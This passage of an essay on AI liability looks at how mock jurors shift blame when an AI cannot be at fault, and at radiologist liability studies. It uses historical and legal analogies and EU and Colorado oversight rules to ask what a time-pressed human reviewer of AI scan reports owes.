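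The experiment had three phases. First, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some rules about compensation and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

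Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 36 per cent put some fault on the AI in at least one story. Three of them happened to give the same first answer about the leaked manuscript, but they moved the AI's 15 per cent in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant's new answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | not allowed |
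| Second participant's new answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | not allowed |
| Third participant's new answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | not allowed |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third moved more than the AI's share to the victim and the user, and reduced the deployer's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation by her own share of the fault, the third participant's change would cut her award from $90,000 to $75,000.

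How often blame "leaks" in this way depends on what counts as a leak. If the deployer should absorb all the blame previously given to the AI, 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI showed leakage to the victim, the user or both. If proportional increases don't count, the figure is 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame, because someone who keeps everyone's relative shares the same has not changed their mind about anyone. The higher figure depends on the assumption that the deployer ought to answer for the AI, a moral and legal position that Nguyen and colleagues explain but do not commit themselves to. Some of the changes counted in the lower figure may also be second thoughts that people would have had anyway. Nobody repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so this can't be ruled out.

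Blame still followed control to a large extent. Participants said whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and was able to prevent it. Nguyen and colleagues then compared pairs of parties that had caused harm unintentionally. In each pair, either one party had both the duty and the ability and the other had only one of them, or one party had one and the other had neither. The first party received at least as much fault as the second in 84 per cent of these comparisons, against 58 per cent if each participant's percentages were shuffled at random. But participants themselves judged who could have prevented the harm, and people may overestimate what a human checker can do.

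Learning how the money would be divided made little difference to how participants assigned blame. Some American states deny all compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault, and others set the limit at half. Participants could have avoided that by lowering the victim's share, and a few did, including one who reduced it from exactly 50 per cent to 49 while giving almost the same reasons as before. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a legal threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 among people not told about it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could let victims collect the full award from any careless deployer or user without tempting many jurors to invent fault. They acknowledge that such a rule would not help when the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim alone.

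### Radiologists in front of mock jurors

A 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI* comes closer to the reviewer's case. About 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

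| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The reviewer's system missed the tumour, so the second and third rows matter most to her. The radiologist got no significant protection when the AI made the same error, but disclosing the AI's error rate helped, especially in the brain bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the lead author, Michael Bernstein, suggests that error rates correct a belief that AI is "magic". They may also help because an abnormality missed by a system that is rarely wrong was probably hard to see. A hospital that never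 measured its system's errors would deprive the reviewer of this useful evidence.

The same group later tested whether people judge a radiologist differently if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. This fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist read the scan first without the AI's result and then again with it. Hospitals usually decide whether there is time for a second reading, so jurors may blame a radiologist for the hospital's schedule.

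People also tend to approve of doctors who agree with an AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults, and German physicians, about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, they rated the two choices about equally reasonable. This might discourage a hospital's reviewer from correcting the AI, which is the reviewer's job. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

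Participants in these studies judged the doctor's conduct and had no option to blame the hospital or the developer. Other research suggests that people separate blame from payment. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. The public may therefore be more willing to let a company cover the patient's loss than to excuse the doctor who signed the report.

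### What short stories leave out

A vignette takes a few minutes to read and states as fact much of what a trial would dispute, such as whether the operator could have prevented the harm. Real jurors hear experts and argue with one another before they decide. They may also pay more attention to the consequences of their findings than Nguyen and colleagues' participants did. Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put more than half of the fault on victims in states where victims who bear that much fault get no compensation. But their study compared cases from different states, so it cannot prove that the rule caused the difference.

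Neither the mock-juror studies nor the experiments with the nurse compared an operator who had signed an acceptance of responsibility with one who had not. In the closest comparison, participants blamed a nurse who approved each decision about as much as one who only monitored the system. This suggests formal approval adds little to the blame that comes from being close to the harm, but approving decisions one at a time is different from agreeing in advance to answer for all of them.

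Researchers could test this directly by telling half of the participants about the reviewer's clause and separately varying whether she had 72 seconds or ten minutes for each scan. They would then ask who should pay the patient, who owes her an explanation, who is to blame and whether anyone deserves punishment. If the clause changed only the answers about payment, the hospital could say that ordinary people accept it as a way to divide costs. If it also made people blame a reviewer who had too little time to find the tumour, that would show that the clause influences public opinion, but a realist would still say that the public was wrong to blame her.

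## When a named person may fairly carry the liability

Some newspapers in Imperial Germany had an editor whose main duty was to serve the prison sentence if an article broke the law, for example by insulting the emperor. People called him the *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", because the German word for sitting is also slang for serving time. While he was in prison, the people who really ran the paper went on publishing. Like the reviewer, he had agreed to answer for work that others controlled.

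### The sitting editor

The German press law of 1874 banned censorship but required every newspaper to print the name of a responsible editor. According to the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Press Law*, courts had to punish this editor as the perpetrator of any crime in the paper's contents, unless "special circumstances" ruled out his guilt. An editor who had only been careless faced a lesser penalty of at most a year in prison. He could avoid that penalty by proving he had taken due care or by identifying the author.

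Knowingly printing a false name was a crime in itself. But in *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs*, an 1889 essay defending the system, Gerland explains that the named editor did not have to edit anything and only had to have agreed to the use of his name. Gerland compares him to a loan guarantor. The law assumes that a guarantor will monitor the borrower's finances, but he has to pay whether he does or not.

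The Imperial Court excused the editor only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious illness or a typesetter changing the text without his knowledge. Choosing to be away did not excuse him, and neither did even being unable to read the language of the article. Gerland approved, because some editors left risky articles unread so that they could plead ignorance.

In *Nochmals die strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit des Redakteurs*, Loening replied that the court had misread the law. Suppose an editor takes a short holiday without naming a substitute, and his paper prints a state secret while he is away. On the court's view, he must serve at least two years' penal servitude for treason. Loening thought the editor had only failed to supervise his paper, for which the maximum penalty was one year. He also pointed out that the court's reading made the lesser penalty pointless, since every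 careless editor would count as a perpetrator.

Gerland's argument is reasonable for an editor who could have read the article and removed it, but much weaker for a figurehead whose colleagues would have ignored him. The threat of prison gives the figurehead a reason to prevent crimes but no means of doing so, and the newspaper can accept his prison sentences as a routine part of doing business.

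His consent makes his imprisonment less unfair than jailing a stranger would be, especially if he believed in the paper's cause, but it does not make him guilty of writing the article. He may be to blame for knowingly lending his name so that others could break the law safely. How bad that is depends on what they published. It is a serious wrong if he helped the paper ruin someone with a false accusation, but hard to condemn if he helped it make fun of the emperor.

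If the reviewer took the job to catch errors and believed she could, she has not done even that. Under Loening's distinction, she can be liable for checking a report carelessly without being treated as if she had made the system's mistake herself.

### Unused power and missing power

Courts have held figureheads liable when they had real power and ignored it. In *Francis v United Jersey Bank* (1981), the New Jersey Supreme Court held the estate of Lillian Pritchard liable for more than $10 million that her sons had taken from the family firm, a broker that handled other companies' insurance money. Pritchard was a director and the largest shareholder, but she knew almost nothing about the business and never read its short annual accounts, which listed the withdrawals as loans to shareholders. Her estate's lawyers argued unsuccessfully that she had been old, grieving for her husband and dominated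 by her sons.

The court answered that the law has no place for a "dummy" director. Someone who does not understand the business must learn about it or refuse the post. The court also concluded that Pritchard's sons would probably have stopped if she had objected and threatened to sue.

This counts against a reviewer who signs without looking at the scans, but much less against one who reads as carefully as she can in 72 seconds. She too could object or resign, but the hospital would probably hire someone else and carry on. Pritchard's sons could not have ignored their mother so easily, because she owned nearly half the company.

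John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found fresh signs of rodents when they returned. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but not that he intended it or knew about it.

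The Court added that an officer could defend himself with evidence that he had been "powerless" to prevent the violation. Prosecutors would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. This defence matters because penalties under the *Park* rule can include prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two executives whose company's eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

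A realist can still object to convicting an executive who took every reasonable precaution. But if a similar law covered scan reading, the hospital could not satisfy it by naming the reviewer. She could defend herself by showing that she had no say over the pace or the software, which is a broader defence than the Imperial Court allowed the sitting editor. Prosecutors would then have to look for someone who did have a say.

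### Whether consent and pay are enough

The hospital can reply that it is asking the reviewer to accept financial liability, not criminal liability. Liability to pay cannot always require control, because then nobody could insure a house. An insurer pays for storm damage it could not prevent, and a mother who guarantees her son's rent may have to pay it even though she cannot make him pay on time. Both may lose money through no fault of their own, and people generally accept both arrangements.

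The hospital is right about control, but an insurer has advantages that the reviewer lacks. It has records of past storms, can turn down a house on the coast, and sets its own price. It also has the money to pay, since European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their risk of ruin to roughly 0.5 per cent a year.

Suppose the hospital pays the reviewer an extra 5 dollars an hour to accept the clause, which comes to 10,000 dollars for a 2,000-hour year. If the reports she signs lead to one claim a year on average, and the claims are independent, she has about a 63 per cent chance of facing at least one in the first year. A single claim would take all of her 150,000 dollars, which is fifteen years of the extra pay. The hospital is paying her to act as an insurer, but no regulator would let an insurer charge so little or run so high a risk of ruin.

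Some people accept the possibility of ruin. Until the 1990s, most of the money behind the Lloyd's of London insurance market came from wealthy individuals called Names, who promised to cover losses without limit and usually left the choice of risks to professional underwriters. When asbestos claims and a series of disasters produced losses of about £8 billion, many Names lost nearly everything. Their main complaint was that Lloyd's had recruited them without telling them how bad the asbestos claims would be, and they did not generally argue that people without control should never have to pay. English courts rejected their allegations of fraud, but the complaint about disclosure was sound in principle, because someone who accepts an unlimited loss needs to know what the other side knows about it.

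The leading English case on this kind of knowledge concerns wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords said that a bank in this situation must take reasonable steps to make sure that the wife understands what she is signing. It normally does so by getting confirmation from a solicitor who has advised her:

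- The bank must tell the solicitor how much the husband already owes, how much more he wants to borrow, and why.
- The solicitor must meet the wife without her husband, and explain in plain language that she could lose her home.
- They should discuss what other money the couple could use to repay the debt.
- The solicitor must make clear that she has a choice, and ask whether she wants to negotiate, for example over a limit on her liability.

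If the wife still wants to sign, she normally may, even if the bargain is poor. The judges did not want to make family homes useless as security, because many small businesses depend on loans secured against them. Similarly, a reviewer might sensibly accept some liability in return for much better pay, and a ban on all such agreements would remove that option.

The safeguards in *Etridge* apply when the relationship between the guarantor and the borrower is not commercial, so they would not directly cover a professional's contract with a hospital. But in *Credit Lyonnais v Burch* (1996), the Court of Appeal set aside a junior employee's unlimited guarantee of the debts of her employer's company. She had signed it and put up her flat as security so that the company could raise its overdraft by 20,000 pounds. She gained nothing from the deal, and nobody told her how much the company already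 owed. The bank had urged her to see a solicitor, but she did not.

If the hospital followed *Etridge*, it would give the reviewer's lawyer the system's error rate, the planned pace and the size of past claims. The lawyer would tell her that missing one faint tumour could cost her everything she owns, and would probably try to negotiate a cap. She would also need to be able to refuse the clause and keep the job, or have other work to go to, because knowing how bad the bargain was would not by itself help her avoid it.

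Advice alone does not make the price fair or give the reviewer the money to pay. But if the hospital also bought her an insurance policy that covered the full liability, the arrangement would be hard to criticise, even though she could not have caught the tumour. Some guarantors are unpaid, and a mother who knows her son's finances may reasonably guarantee his rent out of love, but the reviewer has no such reason to protect the hospital from its losses.

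### What the law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to do more than name a responsible person. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk systems, which include most AI used as a medical device, must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

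EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone both articles until December 2027 for AI in listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither article makes the overseer personally liable. If the hospital breaches Article 26, it can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though countries can limit fines on public bodies.

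The articles set no minimum time for a review, but 72 seconds might still breach them. If the reviewer can override a report only by finding an error, and the required pace leaves her no time to look for one, her authority to override is of little use. A hospital could answer that 72 seconds is plenty for a clear X-ray of a broken finger. That may be true, and it is a good reason to vary the review time with the difficulty of the scan.

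The Colorado General Assembly put a more detailed definition into Senate Bill 26-189. "Meaningful human review" requires a person who:

- has authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output; and
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its important limitations, the kinds of data behind it, and the main factors that produced it.

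On this definition, the reviewer would have to look at the scan itself, not just the system's draft, and know where the system tends to fail. The fourth requirement concerns what she actually does, which a job description cannot prove. A hospital could test this by occasionally giving her a scan with a known tumour and a draft report that misses it. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

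The definition applies only to reviews that people can request after an automated system has contributed to a decision against them, which companies must offer only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce this right. The state also exempts most hospitals from these sections, except for decisions about employment, so the definition would not govern the reviewer's work. It is still a useful test of whether she is a nominal human. She probably meets the first requirement for individual reports, may meet the third, and fails the last if the hospital has not told her how the system goes wrong.

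English negligence law puts more of the burden on professionals. According to Clyde & Co, the UK taskforce thinks that someone who fails to oversee an AI system's output properly risks being found negligent, and that a poor understanding of the tool makes it harder to show reasonable care. The reviewer's ignorance could therefore count against her if she skipped available training, but it could hardly count against her if the hospital never measured the tool's errors and she had nothing to learn from.

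Clyde & Co also advises clinicians who use chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how the answer fitted the patient, and why they agreed with it. That is sensible for a doctor with one difficult case, but for a reviewer with 72 seconds per scan, even a 20-second note would leave only 52 seconds to look at the scan.

### The liability sink

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and Porter, 2024) compares doctors who absorb the legal consequences of an AI system's errors to heat sinks, which draw heat away from the more delicate parts of a machine. The term "liability sink" resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone" but concerns legal claims more than public blame.

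The Medical Protection Society, which helped to fund that article, supports more than 300,000 doctors, dentists and other health professionals. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026) warned that British doctors could be held wholly liable for following a wrong suggestion from an AI system, and could also face a claim for rejecting one that turned out to be right. The Society considers this unfair because doctors have little control over such systems and may not understand how the systems reach their conclusions.

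One of its hypothetical cases resembles the reviewer's. A 64-year-old man with a persistent cough has a chest X-ray, and an AI system finds nothing wrong. A consultant radiologist, reassured by this, also reports nothing serious. Six months later, doctors discover lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies within a few months. A second look at the first X-ray shows an abnormality that should have led to further tests. The Society thinks that both the radiologist and the developer should be liable.

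The Society therefore does not argue that a doctor should escape liability for missing something visible. It wants Parliament to treat AI systems as products and make developers strictly liable for defects, as the EU's Directive does. The Society helps its members deal with negligence claims, so it has an interest in moving liability to developers. The risk it warns of is plausible but not yet measured, and it admits that nobody will know for years how many AI claims doctors will face.

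Who pays depends on where the doctor works. In a press release, the Medical Protection Society says claims may default to the NHS, at taxpayers' expense, and to doctors in private practice who arrange their own cover. A doctor employed by an NHS hospital will therefore rarely pay a patient from her own savings, though she may still face a complaint, a disciplinary hearing or months of worry. The reviewer runs the same risks and must also pay, as an uninsured contractor who has promised to cover the hospital's losses.

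Contracts can make a named person more likely to carry the liability. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports the Society's complaint that suppliers of medical AI sometimes limit or exclude their own responsibility. A hospital that cannot recover a loss from its supplier has more reason to look for someone else to bear it.

The Society's proposal would help a patient who could prove a defect but would do little for the reviewer. Her promise to the hospital would still stand, because product liability law governs what companies owe to injured people, not what a hospital can recover from its contractors. To protect her, Parliament would need something closer to California's rule that employers must reimburse employees, and would have to extend it to contractors. The UK health department said it would review the Society's recommendations, according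 to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*, and the body that handles claims against the NHS is drafting guidance on AI liability.

### What the reviewer owes

The reviewer should not have to reimburse the hospital for missing a tumour that nobody could have found in 72 seconds. She lacked control, which does not settle the question alone, but her extra pay was also too small for the risk and she cannot cover the loss. Her consent justifies the reimbursement clause even less if the hospital withheld the error rate from her or she had no other work available.

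If she skimmed a scan on which she could have seen the tumour, there is a better case for making her pay something, but not for taking everything she has. A cap would protect her from ruin, but a low one may not make her more careful. If careful reading takes effort worth 20,000 dollars a year to her and prevents one harm every four years, as before, she would have to face more than 80,000 dollars per harm to have a sufficient financial reason to be careful. The hospital could get the same care at much less risk to her by using test scans and replacing reviewers who keep failing them.

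She is answerable to the patient for her own part, and owes an honest account of how long she looked, what she saw, and whether she had ever complained about the pace. This is fair even if she did nothing wrong, and it is a small burden. The developer and the managers still owe their own explanations. A contract that names her as solely responsible but forbids her to speak to patients would prevent her from giving this account, which is the one thing she can fairly be asked for. Fear of a lawsuit is a weaker reason for silence than people often assume, because under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence in England and Wales.

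If she used the 72 seconds as well as anyone could, she is not to blame for missing the tumour. She might be to blame for continuing to sign if she knew the pace was dangerous, could reasonably have refused, and never warned anyone. If she skimmed, she is to blame for that, and the managers may also be to blame for a schedule that encouraged it.

Nothing in the case so far justifies punishing her, and even careless reading would not normally be a crime. In 2012 an English optometrist, Honey Rose, examined a seven-year-old boy and failed to look properly at images that showed swelling at the back of his eye. He died five months later from a build-up of fluid in his brain. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017. It held that the risk of death had to be serious and obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she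 would have known if she had examined the images. Her regulator still brought disciplinary proceedings.

The ruling seems to reward people for not looking, which is what worried Gerland about editors. But the court was deciding whether her carelessness amounted to manslaughter, and a regulator can end someone's career for carelessness that falls short of that. A reviewer who signed hundreds of reports without opening the scans would deserve to lose her right to do the job. If she knew that patients were likely to be seriously harmed and signed anyway, criminal punishment could be fair too.

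The hospital could alter these verdicts by changing the job:

| What the hospital changes | Payment | Answerability | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time: ten minutes for each scan | Stronger case for a capped share if she is careless | She must explain why she passed a tumour she had time to find | She is to blame if she carelessly misses it | Only for extreme carelessness or knowingly endangering patients |
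| Authority: she can slow the pace or switch off the system | Little change, as she still can't afford the loss | She must also explain why the work continued | She is to blame if she keeps a pace she should know is unsafe | A law like the one in *Park* could fairly apply to her |
| Information: she knows the error rate and the system's weak points | The clause becomes a better-informed bargain, but remains unaffordable | She can tell the patient about known weaknesses | She is to blame if she ignores a weakness she had time to check | Fairer if she knowingly ignores a serious danger |
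| Insurance: the hospital buys a policy that covers the whole liability | Fair, even if she could not have found the tumour | No change | No change | No change |

A hospital that makes only one of these changes can leave her worse off. Suppose it tells her that the system often misses faint tumours near the edge of the lung, but still allows her only 72 seconds. She now knows which scans need more time. If she takes it, she falls behind and may lose her job, and if she keeps signing at the same pace, she can no longer plead ignorance. The information helps her only if she can set those scans aside for a slower reading without penalty.
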